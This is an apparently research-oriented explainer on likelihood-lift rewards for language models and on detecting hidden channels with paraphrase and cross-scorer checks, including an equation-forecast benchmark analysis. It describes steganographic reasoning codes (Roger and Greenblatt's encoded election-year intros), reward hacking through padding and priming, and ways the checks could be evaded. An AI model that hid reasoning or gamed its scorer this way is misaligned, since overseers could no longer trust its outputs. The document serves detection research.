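# Paraphrasing and cross-scorer transfer as checks on hidden channels in likelihood-rewarded text

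## Likelihood rewards, hidden channels and the two checks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers mostly use these probabilities to generate text, but they also use them to grade it. One model writes something, such as a chain of reasoning, a plan or a forecast, and a model then computes how much more probable a known answer becomes when that text precedes it. The reward grows with the increase in probability.

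Such a reward is appealing because it needs no judge. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earned high rewards, works well in mathematics and programming because a simple program can check the result. No program can check the next chapter of a novel or an explanation in chemistry, but people have already written plenty of good ones, and any of them can serve as the known answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists about a dozen such methods.

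The reward measures a text's effect on a model, and a text can have that effect for reasons unrelated to what it tells a human reader. It might contain a code or exploit an oddity of the one model grading it. Two easy ways to look for this are to reword the text and grade it again, or to grade it with a different model.

Papers on the subject use many names for the same parts, so this section defines four terms. The writer is the model that produces the rewarded text. The scorer is the model whose probabilities set the reward. The target is the known answer, continuation or internal state that the text should make easier to predict. A hidden channel is any way the text raises the reward other than through the meaning an ordinary reader would take from it.

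### Likelihood lift

Write X for the context the scorer sees, Z for the writer's text, and Y for the target, which has T tokens. The scorer's probability for Y is a product of T factors, one for each token given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one takes logarithms and adds. The likelihood lift is then

(1/T) [log p(Y | X, Z) − log p(Y | X)],

the average gain in log-probability per target token from adding Z to the prompt. This is the form that Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, uses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

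Suppose the target is "heavy rain tomorrow" and each word counts as one token. Without any added text, the scorer gives the three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20, a product of 0.01. Adding the sentence "A storm front arrives overnight" raises the probabilities to 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50, a product of 0.16, which makes the target 16 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, and dividing by three gives a lift of 0.92 nats per token.

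A single very unlikely token can cancel the gains from all the others. If the added sentence had made "tonight" so probable that the probability of "tomorrow" fell to 0.001, the lift would be −1.15, even though the first two words had become much easier to predict. Ranard often saw this in equations and therefore treats any token log-probability below −2 as −2. With that floor, the lift in this example is +0.39.

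Some methods report perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability, where lower is better. A percentage improvement in perplexity is a lift in other units and equals 100 × (1 − e^(−lift)). Other methods leave out the second term of the formula and reward log p(Y | X, Z) alone. This has limited effect because most training algorithms compare candidate texts only with others for the same prompt. The second term does not depend on Z, so both versions rank those candidates in the same order.

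Whether to take the logarithm matters more. A hundred-token answer with a probability of one half per token has a total probability of about 10^(−30), which is too small a reward to learn from. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the variants on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two sets of long free-form answers. Only log-probability worked on all four, and training with plain probability made no progress on the long answers.

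### Who does the scoring

The designer also has to decide whose probabilities to use, and current schemes cover the whole range.

- The policy itself, meaning the model under training: in VeriFree, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reward a reasoning trace with the probability that the same model gives the reference answer after it.
- A frozen snapshot of the policy: in VR-CLI, Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, reward a plan for how much it improves the starting model's perplexity on the real next chapter of a book.
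- A slowly updated copy: *NOVER* (2025) scores with a second model that moves a tenth of the way towards the policy every hundred steps.
- A separate model: Ranard's benchmark scores forecasts by OpenAI and Anthropic models with Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, two open models from unrelated companies, and trains nothing.

The choice of scorer determines which hidden channels can form. With a separate or frozen scorer, only the writer can adapt, by learning to exploit quirks the scorer already has. When the policy scores itself, training changes both the writer and the scorer. Each VeriFree update trains the model as a writer, by making well-scored traces more likely, and as a scorer, by training it to produce the reference answer after the trace it has just written.

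Zhou and colleagues saw a danger in this. Suppose a trace ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. A method that trains the answer at full weight after every trace will push the model to say 6 after reading 7, so its answer no longer matches its reasoning. If this happened often enough, "7" would come to mean 6 between this writer and this scorer. VeriFree weights that part of the update by the answer's probability, so a bad trace contributes little. This is a sensible safeguard, though Zhou and colleagues only hypothesize that rival methods fail this way. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the current policy as scorer. It replaces the model's own answer in the response with the true one and takes the log-likelihood.

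*NOVER* updates its scorer during training, arguing that a frozen scorer becomes mismatched with the policy as the policy improves. Its training runs give this some support and also show reward exploitation. Training failed with only the format and perplexity rewards. Some runs produced overlong, garbled text, and in others the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the question's academic discipline. Updating the scorer helped a lot, but stable training also needed a reward for reasoning traces that were both shorter and better.

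*NOVER* attributes both failures to a mismatch between scorer and policy, but its own formula may also contribute to the overlong text. The formula divides the average log-loss on the answer by 1 + log(trace length) before taking the exponential. If the log-loss is 1 nat per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.35 after a ten-token trace and 1.13 after a thousand-token trace that leaves the log-loss unchanged. Padding therefore raises the reward, and it would still do so with a different scorer in the same formula, so anyone running checks on such a system should first go back to plain lift.

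The baseline term can also vary. In *Dr. Free* (2026), which covers training search agents, a frozen model scores the answer with the full evidence and again with each of several shortcut contexts. The reward is only the margin over the best shortcut. The target can vary too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story earns a bonus for making the model's other stories for the same prompt easier to predict. The rationale is that degenerate outputs don't help much in predicting other outputs, which holds as long as they are not all degenerate in the same way.

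### What a hidden channel can carry

Text, whether coded or plain, can help the scorer predict the target only if the writer has information the scorer lacks or can do something with their shared information that the scorer can't.

One can make this exact. Let p be the true distribution of targets and q the scorer's guess at it. Averaged over many cases, the total lift on a target is

I(Y; Z | X) + D(X) − D(X, Z).

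The first term is the mutual information between the text Z and the target Y given the context X, or how much Z reveals about Y that X does not. D(X) is the scorer's error without Z, measured as the divergence of q from p, and D(X, Z) is its error with Z. So a text can gain lift by adding information about the target or by reducing the scorer's error on what could already be inferred from the context.

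In practice the writer's advantage takes four forms.

The first is a forecast. Ranard's writers are given 10,000 characters of a physics or mathematics paper and predict how an equation ends, while the scorer is given the start of the equation and the prediction. The writer has more evidence and is usually the stronger model.

Other designs withhold the question. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024), the answer has to follow from the reasoning text alone, so the text must include everything relevant from the question. The text therefore carries a lot of information, much of it harmless.

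In VeriFree and similar methods, the writer and the scorer both see the question, and the writer adds a computed answer. The mutual information is zero because the writer has no evidence that the scorer lacks, so all the lift comes from the error terms. The scorer could in principle have computed the answer itself, but with the text it doesn't need to.

The last form is an activation, the list of numbers inside a model at some point in its computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the main system of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a description, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a version whose reward is the negative squared error of the reconstruction. This reward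 is also a log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant, if we treat the reconstruction as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

The activation case deserves the most suspicion of the four because its writer has the target itself, while the other writers have only a guess at it or a way to work it out. The two models also train together, and the squared error does not require the description to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where the reconstruction depends on an explanation's wording even though what the explanation says is false.

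The reward formula doesn't favor hidden information over a plain statement that raises the likelihood equally. The pressure to hide comes from elsewhere in training. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, name two sources, length penalties and penalties on reasoning that the people giving feedback dislike. Likelihood rewards may indirectly add pressure of the first kind, even when no one sets a length penalty. In every setting that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried, log-probability rewards made the reasoning shorter at first, and on long free-form answers it stayed short. Short text isn't necessarily coded, but it leaves less room to explain things properly.

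Lift can also occur without a hidden message. Ranard scored a made-up equation whose right-hand side was a sum of three symbols. With no help, the scorer's average log-probability was −3.31 per token. A correct forecast raised it to −0.01. The sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums" raised it to −1.95, a lift of 1.36 nats, even though it would fit any equation with a sum. A forecast with a wrong symbol raised it by only 0.07. The general sentence had primed the scorer for the kind of text to come. This is one toy equation, but it shows how much of a score can be unrelated to the particular target.

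### Sorting the routes

Two questions about a hidden channel decide which check will find it.

The reward may depend on how a text expresses its content or on the content itself. A rewrite that keeps the meaning can destroy a surface code, which uses wording, spelling, order or format, but it preserves a semantic code, which uses the content.

A private convention works only for one scorer, or for a scorer that trained together with the writer, whereas text that exploits a shared bias, a tendency common to many scorers, scores well with all of them.

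Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to use a code that is both surface and private. They gave the model a user's birth year and a remark about the president elected when the user was a certain age, and trained it to give political answers the user would like. To do that, the model had to work out the election year. They taught it to begin with one of 18 stock introductions, one for each year, instead of reasoning openly. "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. The model matched the user's politics about 80% of the time, against 54% when it answered directly. A control model that opened with a random introduction did no better than the direct one, so the gain came from the match between sentence and year. Two of the six training runs never learned to use the code properly, and the model was taught the code directly rather than developing it in response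 to a reward.

Surface features can also raise a text's likelihood under more than one scorer. A forecast written in exactly the notation and layout of the target paper will help almost any scorer, because language models continue patterns they have just seen. Ranard lists this format priming among the shortcuts a trained writer might discover, along with filling the text with raw passages from the surrounding paper.

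Semantic channels hide a message in what a text says. Roger and Greenblatt note that a writer explaining an abstract idea can choose from many examples, and the choice can encode a message. A paraphraser will reword the example but keep it, so the message survives. They also give a harder case, a large prime number in cryptographic code, which a paraphraser may well suspect but be unable to replace. A semantic channel is private if only one scorer has learned what each example stands for.

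Priming by content is a kind of hidden channel that scorers share. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a follow-up to VR-CLI, reports that the original reward led to very repetitive traces. It therefore subtracts the lift that the same plan gives to a random chapter of a different book, which penalises advice that would suit any chapter. VR-CLI could reward such advice because it gives its full reward for a 2% improvement in perplexity. That is a lift of only 0.02 nats per token, which a few sound generalities about how novels proceed could plausibly supply. *NOVER*'s discipline keyword looks like a smaller example of the same priming, but the experiment tracked only the length of the outputs, so we can't tell from it whether another scorer would also have rewarded the keyword.

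The paraphrase check compares the lift of the original text with the lift of a rewrite that keeps its meaning. An ideal paraphraser's output depends only on what the text means, so two texts with the same meaning lead to the same rewrites, and no difference in their wording can reach any scorer. Semantic routes therefore pass this check, while surface routes fail it even if every model could read them.

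The second check, cross-scorer transfer, measures how much of the lift under the rewarding scorer reappears under a held-out scorer that nobody used to reward the writer or select its text. By definition, the held-out scorer never learned a private convention, so lift from that convention disappears, however deep in the content the code lies. Lift from routes that both scorers share carries over and passes the check. Whether a convention counts as private depends on which model is held out, and a close relative of the original scorer is a poor choice because it may share the same conventions.

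Text that is both semantic and shared in its effect survives both checks. So does honest text, and for the same reasons.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the pattern. Five writers have each read a full football report, while the scorer has seen only its opening paragraph. The target is the report's closing line, which says that the home side won by two goals. Each writer produces one text, with a lift of 0.30 nats per token under the original scorer.

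The honest text predicts that the home side will win by two. The surface-private text is a bland preview that opens with "Overall" for a home win and "In short" for a home defeat, a code this one scorer has learned. The surface-shared text makes no prediction, but it copies the newspaper's headings and abbreviations exactly. The semantic-private text mentions the weather when the home side won and the crowd when it lost. The semantic-shared text explains that match reports tend to end with the winner and the margin.

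Assume that paraphrase costs honest content a tenth of its lift and that the held-out scorer gets a fifth less out of it.

| Text | Original scorer | After paraphrase | Held-out scorer | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Surface, private | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Surface, shared | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Semantic, private | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
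| Semantic, shared | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The first and last rows of the table are identical, so the table can't distinguish a real forecast from a true remark about match reports in general. A better paraphraser or a third scorer would not change that. Telling them apart requires reading the text or testing it against the wrong target, as the VR-CLI follow-up does.

The last column, which combines the two checks, is useful when a text gets its lift through more than one route, even though every text that fails there has already failed one of the single checks. For example, a text might get half its lift from the newspaper's layout and half from the code about weather and crowds. Paraphrasing removes the layout but leaves the code, for a lift of 0.15. The held-out scorer misses the code but still rewards the layout, for a lift of 0.13. Each result suggests that the text is about half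 sound. When the held-out model scores the paraphrased text, the lift falls to 0.02.

### How to misread a result

Paraphrasing can lower scores even when a text hides nothing. When Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 reword ordinary answers to general instructions, the scores fell by 8%. On mathematics problems the loss was small. Likelihood scoring is more sensitive to rewording than a judge of quality, because it depends on how probable the exact target tokens become. In Ranard's toy sum, swapping the last two symbols of a correct forecast changes nothing mathematically, but it lowers the lift from 3.30 to 2.59. Someone reading the paraphrase check naively would mistake that loss of about a fifth for evidence of a hidden code.

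Paraphrasers also add information, which is worse because it hides a problem. A paraphraser that sees the question may solve it and write the answer into its rewrite, so the lift persists even if the original contained nothing useful. Roger and Greenblatt worried about this with the version of their paraphraser that reads the question, so they compared its output with answers the same model had written from scratch. On the mathematics problems the paraphrases were clearly better, so they did draw on the original. The same control works for lift if the paraphraser writes its own text from the context alone and the lift from that text is measured for comparison. A paraphraser that can read a hidden code may also preserve it, which is why Roger and Greenblatt want one too weak to understand the code.

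A held-out scorer may be less capable than the original. If it cannot follow an algebraic argument, even a genuine one gives it no lift, and the result looks exactly like a private convention. A stronger scorer may also show little lift, because it already gives the target a high probability without the text. Lift can never exceed −(1/T) log p(Y | X), since no probability exceeds one. Scoring the target itself in place of the writer's text, as Ranard does for reference, shows roughly how much lift is possible.

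Most text probably mixes honest content with a hidden code, since training doesn't push the writer to drop honest content when it learns a code. Suppose the lift in the football example is 0.30, with 0.20 from a real forecast and 0.10 from the code in the opening word, and that paraphrasing reduces it to 0.19. We can't tell whether this 37% loss is large without knowing how much lift clean text loses under the same paraphraser.

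### Correcting for the baseline

Text written for the same targets by an unrewarded writer, such as the same model before training, can serve as a baseline. It goes through the same paraphraser and scorers, and its drop in score is compared with the drop for the rewarded text. Any effect that rewording or a change of scorer has on ordinary text will show up in both.

When the two texts start from different lifts, fractions work better than raw differences. Let r be the share of its lift that the unrewarded text keeps under a check. If the check removes the hidden part completely and treats honest content the same in both texts, then

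hidden part = original lift − (lift after the check) / r.

Suppose that in the football example the unrewarded text falls from 0.20 to 0.18 under paraphrase, so r is 0.90. The mixed text falls from 0.30 to 0.19, and the formula gives 0.30 − 0.19/0.90, or about 0.09. The true figure was 0.10, and the estimate is slightly low because some of the code survived the paraphrase. With the held-out scorer, the unrewarded text falls from 0.20 to 0.16 and the mixed text from 0.30 to 0.16, so the estimate is 0.10. The two checks agree because the code was both surface and private. An excess under paraphrase alone would have pointed to a surface route that many models share, while an excess under the held-out scorer alone would have pointed to a private code in the content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) uses a related measure, the difference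 between two readers' gains, each measured against its own baseline.

Finding a good unrewarded writer is harder than the arithmetic, because the writer's texts must produce some lift before any can be lost. Before training, Gurung and Lapata's model wrote plans that made the next chapter 0.06% less predictable on average, so there was no lift from which to calculate the share lost. Alternatives are a stronger model that was not trained on the reward, or summaries written by people. Using the untrained model's highest-scoring texts partly defeats the purpose, because selection by the scorer favours the same quirks that training would.

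Rewarded text may also show an excess drop without any hidden code, because it is denser. If training compresses a page of reasoning into three lines, each word carries more information, so a careless paraphrase does more damage than it would to the original page. Comparing texts of similar length reduces this problem, and using a paraphraser shown to keep every claim reduces it further.

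## Equation forecasts scored by two unrelated models

The amount of lift that ordinary text loses when the scorer changes is a baseline for how much a rewarded text should lose. Ranard's May 2026 benchmark gives a good indication of this baseline. It scores the same forecasts with Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, and no writer was optimized against either model, so gaming cannot explain a drop in lift from one scorer to the other.

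### The task and the scoring prompt

Ranard took 1,363 displayed equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers and cut each one partway through. The writer supplies the rest in LaTeX. It is told to write only the continuation and is given a suggested length, such as 130 characters.

The writers are two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the much weaker GPT-5.4 nano, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Each ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden working a model does before it answers. At the highest level, GPT-5.5 produced about 4,800 tokens of working per equation, none of which went to the scorer.

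The scoring prompt presents the equation twice. The first copy, after the comment "First equation", joins the visible start to the forecast so that it looks like a finished equation. The second, after the comment "Same equation", contains only the visible start, where the prompt ends. The scorer then gives a probability to each token of the true ending. Because copying the first equation is the natural continuation, a perfect forecast makes the true ending almost certain.

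A forecast should also help the scorer more than text from the paper would in the same space. In Ranard's main control, the scorer therefore reads the passage just before the equation and then the equation's visible start, with no repeated equation. That passage is 40 characters longer than the true ending. In a pilot, Ranard put the same passage where the forecast normally goes, but this did no better than leaving the place empty, so the benchmark uses the main control, which is harder to beat.

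### Why the score has a floor

Ranard sets a floor of −2 on each token's log-probability because a confident forecast makes the scorer confident too. Where the true ending differs from the forecast, the scorer can then give the true token a tiny probability.

This affects weak writers most. Without the floor, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts made the true endings less predictable than the context control did, with lifts between −0.048 and −0.089 under Qwen3-8B. The floor raised the lifts for the same forecasts to between 0.080 and 0.108. It raised the lift for GPT-5.5 at high effort from 0.134 to 0.201.

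A floor could inflate the scores of bad forecasts, so Ranard repeated the analysis with a floor at −3 and with two smooth formulas that shrink large losses. GPT-5.5 with any reasoning still ranked above Opus 4.7, followed by GPT-5.4 nano. With a looser floor of −5, the earlier problem began to return, and the weakest nano setting scored just below zero when Kimi K2.6 was the scorer.

The floor also reduces the reward for vague text. In Ranard's toy sum, the general sentence about sums had a much larger raw lift than a forecast with a wrong symbol, but with the floor it scores 0.44 and the forecast scores 0.64. Vague text often helps by making a very unlikely token somewhat less unlikely. With the floor, moving a token from −6 to −3 adds nothing to the score, so this kind of priming loses much of its value. A floor is an easy way to add this protection when lift is used as a reward, although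 one toy sum is thin evidence of how much it helps in practice.

Two of Ranard's worked examples give clipped scores for real equations. A score of zero would mean the scorer assigned probability 1 to every token.

One paper lists Jack polynomials, a family of special functions. The visible text stopped near the end of the second polynomial, so the writer had to finish it and give the third. GPT-5.5 did so with small formatting differences, while nano finished the second and then repeated it. The scores were −0.402 with no forecast, −0.316 with recent context, −0.231 with GPT-5.5's forecast and −0.374 with nano's. Even GPT-5.5's forecast, which had the right mathematics, recovered less than half of the possible gain.

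In the other example, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the general form of the ending, which raised the score from −0.566 to −0.279. Recent context alone raised it more, to −0.245, presumably because the preceding lines of the paper contained much of the same expression.

### What changes under the second scorer

The table gives each writer's average lift over the context control. The last two columns follow from the first two.

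| Writer and reasoning effort | Qwen3-8B | Kimi K2.6 | Difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.197 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 0.191 | 0.158 | 0.033 | 83% |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.031 | 83% |
| Opus 4.7, low | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.032 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.034 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 70% |
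| GPT-5.4 nano, medium | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 61% |

Both scorers rank the nine settings in the same order, but the share of lift that carries over ranges from 85% for the best writer to 61% for the worst. Treating any share below 75% as a sign of a private convention would flag GPT-5.4 nano at every setting, although it never had an incentive to develop one.

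The difference column shows that every writer loses about 0.03 nats, however good its forecasts are. The gap between the best and the worst writer is 0.121 under both scorers. Turning on low-effort reasoning improves GPT-5.5 by 0.025 under Qwen3-8B and 0.026 under Kimi K2.6. So whatever makes one forecast better than another transfers almost completely between the two scorers.

That loss probably has little to do with the forecasts. The lift is the score with the forecast minus the score with recent context. If the context raises Kimi K2.6's score more than Qwen3-8B's, or the two-equation prompt raises it less, every writer's lift drops by the same amount. This is an inference from the table. Confirming it would require the separate scores for context and for an empty prompt under both models, but Ranard's detailed comparison of controls uses Qwen3-8B.

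The correction formula from the previous section assumes that clean text loses a fixed fraction of its lift, so it fails when the loss is a fixed amount. If GPT-5.5 at high effort is the clean baseline, with r = 0.85, and nano at low effort is the suspect, the formula gives a hidden part of 0.080 − 0.049/0.85, or about 0.022. This is more than a quarter of nano's lift, and all of it is spurious. Subtracting the baseline's loss of 0.031 from nano's lift before comparing the two scores gives a hidden part of zero. Scoring only one clean writer can't establish which correction is right, so it is better to score several of different strength.

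The share of the lift that carries over also depends on the floor. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, it is 85% with the floor at −2, 79% at −3, 67% at −5 and 96% with no floor. A transfer figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the score treats unlikely tokens.

#### Different tokens

The two scorers also split text into tokens differently, which complicates comparing their average losses per token. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) illustrate this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* with untrained models that spread their probability evenly over their vocabularies. Such a model has an average loss of log V per token, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so the model with the smallest vocabulary looks best even though none has learned anything.

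Lift is divided by the number of tokens in the ending, so it depends on how each scorer splits the text. Suppose a forecast makes an ending more probable by 8 nats in total under both scorers, and one scorer splits the ending into 40 tokens and the other into 47. The lifts are 0.20 and 0.17, a drop that looks just like GPT-5.5's in the table. But tokenization alone can't explain the table, because higher token counts would also shrink the gaps between writers, and those gaps did not shrink.

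Scores from models with different tokenizers are usually compared by dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the result still depends on the tokenizer. On the same English text, untrained models using two released tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, had scores 0.88 bits per byte apart. This is less of a problem for lift, because a model that gives every token equal probability gives the target the same probability with or without a forecast, so its lift is zero under any tokenizer. Lift per byte would therefore be a reasonable way to compare two scorers, as long as nobody applies a floor to each token first.

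#### A larger loss within one family

Related scorers can also disagree about the size of a lift. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, had 20 models write peer reviews of research papers. They measured how much each review raised the probability that two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave to a human review of the same paper. The two versions' rankings of the writing models agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

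The lifts were only 36% to 43% as large under the larger scorer. When both scorers were also given the paper's abstract and a summary of the strengths and weaknesses its authors had stated, no writer kept more than 29% of its lift, and one writer's lift turned slightly negative. The larger model can probably predict more of a review unaided, so another review helps it less. Because the writers also hadn't been trained on these scores, a large loss of lift is weak evidence of a private convention. A change in the ranking deserves more attention.

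Single examples are weak evidence. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to high improved the average score under both scorers, but improved scores on only 39% of equations under Qwen3-8B and 52% under Kimi K2.6. Ranard therefore interprets the benchmark statistically, and anyone running a transfer check should do the same.

### Controls for priming and copied context

Priming and similar shortcuts can work on both scorers, so Ranard tested for them separately with increasingly demanding controls. GPT-5.5 wrote the forecasts at high effort, the scorer was Qwen3-8B, and the test covered 731 equations from 74 papers. The table gives lifts over the two-equation prompt without a forecast.

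| What the scorer has to work with | Lift |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0 |
| Recent context, same length as in the main control | 0.096 |
| Recent context, three times as long | 0.164 |
| Recent context, with a scorer fine-tuned to use it | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The true ending in place of the forecast | 0.569 |

The forecast scores just over half as much as the true ending. Recent context alone scores about a sixth as much as the true ending, and even when its length is tripled, it scores well below the forecast. A writer that filled its forecast with passages copied from the paper (context stuffing) would have trouble matching these results.

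The fine-tuned control is the most demanding. Ranard fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict equation endings from recent context, without a forecast, by training a small set of added weights. The training used the clipped score and papers that were not in the test. Because training can adjust the scorer's weights directly to improve its predictions, while a text can prime the scorer only through its input, the fine-tuned scorer's results should include most of what generic priming could achieve.

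Ranard evaluated this control on 220 equations from 25 papers. GPT-5.5's forecasts with the ordinary scorer still beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082 (standard error 0.013), but GPT-5.4 nano's did not. Nano's forecasts did better than same-length context under the ordinary scorer. However, a scorer that models the genre well could have done as well without them, so their lift is poor evidence of real forecasting.

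The control covers three shortcuts: raw context stuffing, rearranged text from nearby in the paper, and reusable phrases or formats that prepare the scorer for the task. Ranard says it leaves two others untested.

The control tests whether context and priming can account for the lift without a forecast. A writer that added priming to a genuine forecast would pass because of the forecast, and the control would not detect the extra reward from priming.

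A writer could also find a peculiar string that makes one scorer behave in an odd way that no natural fine-tuning would reproduce. Ranard says testing for the remaining tricks would require optimizing text directly against a frozen scorer. A held-out scorer should help against peculiar strings, but less against added priming.

Ranard argues that the prompt limits what such tricks can achieve. The layout encourages copying, so the true ending is the best thing to put in the first equation. A trick that carries no information about the particular equation should not come close to that on hundreds of different equations. Strong forecasts are often near the limit already. GPT-5.5 at high effort scored −0.10 or better under Qwen3-8B on 16.3% of the equations, which leaves almost no room for improvement on those equations.

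This is a good argument that tricks can't replace forecasting, but it is less convincing at ruling out tricks used alongside forecasting. The average forecast still falls 0.271 short of the true ending, and training will reinforce any trick that closes even a small part of that gap.

### The cost of harmless rewording

Swapping two symbols in a correct forecast also lowers its lift under the clipped score. In Ranard's toy sum, the true equation is Z = X + A + B, where the letters are just symbols. The forecast X + A + B has a clipped lift of 1.534 over the empty prompt, while X + B + A has 1.135, a loss of about 26% with no code present. When the target is X + B + A instead, the swap lowers the lift from 1.911 to 1.484, a loss of 22%.

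Putting A and B in the wrong order lowers the score almost entirely at one token. After the forecast X + B + A, the scorer gives B a high probability following "X +", but the true ending has A there. The wrong order barely affects the final B. Qwen3-8B gives it a probability of 0.993 after "X + A +", compared with 0.998 when the forecast has the right order and 0.644 when there is no forecast.

The floor was meant to penalize this kind of mismatch less, and it does reduce the absolute loss, from 0.71 to 0.40 nats per token. But it reduces the total lift proportionally more, from 3.30 to 1.53, so the share lost rises from 21% to 26%. A paraphrase check that reports percentages would look slightly worse with the floor than without it.

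A single mismatched token lowers the per-token score less in a longer equation. The loss of 0.40 comes from one token at the floor in a five-token target. In an ending of 40 tokens, one such mismatch would lower the score by 0.05 nats per token, which is still a quarter of GPT-5.5's best average lift over the context control.

Ranard ran no paraphrase check, so we can only infer how one would work on formulas. A faithful rewrite of a forecast could easily reorder a sum, move a factor or change the notation, and each change could lower the score by several hundredths of a nat. It would then be quite ordinary for the lift to fall by a quarter. The same should hold for code, quotations and any other target whose exact form determines the score.

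LaTeX makes this worse because one printed formula has many possible sources, and a paraphraser can choose any of them. In *tmu*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a squared x, which looks the same with or without braces around the 2, and a fraction, which has two common commands. They propose a format with essentially one source for each printed formula. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 formulas, the loss settled at about 0.4 in their format and 0.7 in LaTeX. They attribute the difference to LaTeX's redundancy, but some of it may come from how the two formats divide into tokens, since their per-token losses are not comparable.

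Comparing the lift lost to paraphrasing with the loss for an unrewarded writer helps, but it may not be enough. A writer trained on lift could legitimately learn the notation common in a given kind of paper. Its forecasts would then match the target's form more often than an untrained writer's, so they would lose more lift when paraphrased. When the score depends on an equation's exact source, predicting the notation is arguably part of the forecast, but the paraphrase check would still flag it.

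Paraphrasing seems to lower scores less for prose. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reword human peer reviews, and the average lift fell by 0.06 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. Deleting every other sentence lowered it by 0.40. However, their method reduces the effect of rewording because GPT-4o first rewrites both the review and the target in a standard style. When a different Llama model did that rewriting, rewording by Llama 3.1 raised the lift by 0.12 standard deviations. So a paraphrase can raise a score through style alone, and a reliable check needs more than one paraphraser.

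#### Rewording the target as well

Rewording the target instead of the forecast can also change likelihood scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice tests in which a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. They replaced each correct answer with the most probable of several paraphrases, as scored by the model, and left the wrong answers unchanged. For a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on a science test rose by about 8 points. Doing the same to the wrong answers lowered it by about 12 points. Favouring one side was bound to shift accuracy, but the size of the shift shows how much the wording of a target can matter.

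Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem. Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, then gave each the test in its own language. The English model led by 5.3 points. Subtracting each answer's log-probability without the question, which gives a score of the same form as lift, reduced the lead only to 4.4 points. The two models did equally well when they had to write out their own answers.

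Their remedy is to score every option in up to six phrasings and keep the best. The same idea would also work for the toy sum. Against the target X + B + A, the forecast X + B + A scores −0.011. If either order of the target counts, this forecast's lift over the empty prompt is 1.53, the same as for the forecast that matched the original, and rewording no longer lowers it. A paraphrase check on formulas could therefore score each rewrite against several equivalent endings. Finding equivalent endings is trivial for a sum of three symbols but much harder for a real equation, where a computer algebra system might help.

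### Longer passages

Ranard also tried the method on ordinary technical writing, using 661 cuts from 40 papers. The writer models predicted roughly the next 1,800 characters of mixed prose and LaTeX, and the scorer received the first 1,000 characters of each forecast as notes on what was coming. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the lift over recent context was 0.035 nats per token on the first 50 tokens of the true text and 0.011 on the first 400. More reasoning did not steadily improve the results, but GPT-5.5 still did clearly better than GPT-5.4 nano.

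Lifts this small are hard to use in the checks because changes in them are difficult to detect. A rewrite that removed a quarter of the lift over 400 tokens would change it by about 0.003, while the standard error of the lift is 0.002. Scoring the original and the rewrite on the same passages would reduce the noise, but a convincing result would probably still need many more than 661 passages. Scoring only the opening of each continuation would also help, because the effect is largest there.

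Fine-tuning also matters more in this setting. Ranard trained one version of Qwen3-8B to use forecasts and another to use recent context, and tested both on new papers. The version trained to use forecasts did better than the other on short openings under the clipped score, but not when the score's floor was removed. Ranard treats this comparison as exploratory.

### No writer trained on the score

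The study ran no reinforcement learning, so its results show that strong models' ordinary forecasts contain real information about equations, but not what the same models would write after thousands of updates that reward whatever raises the score.

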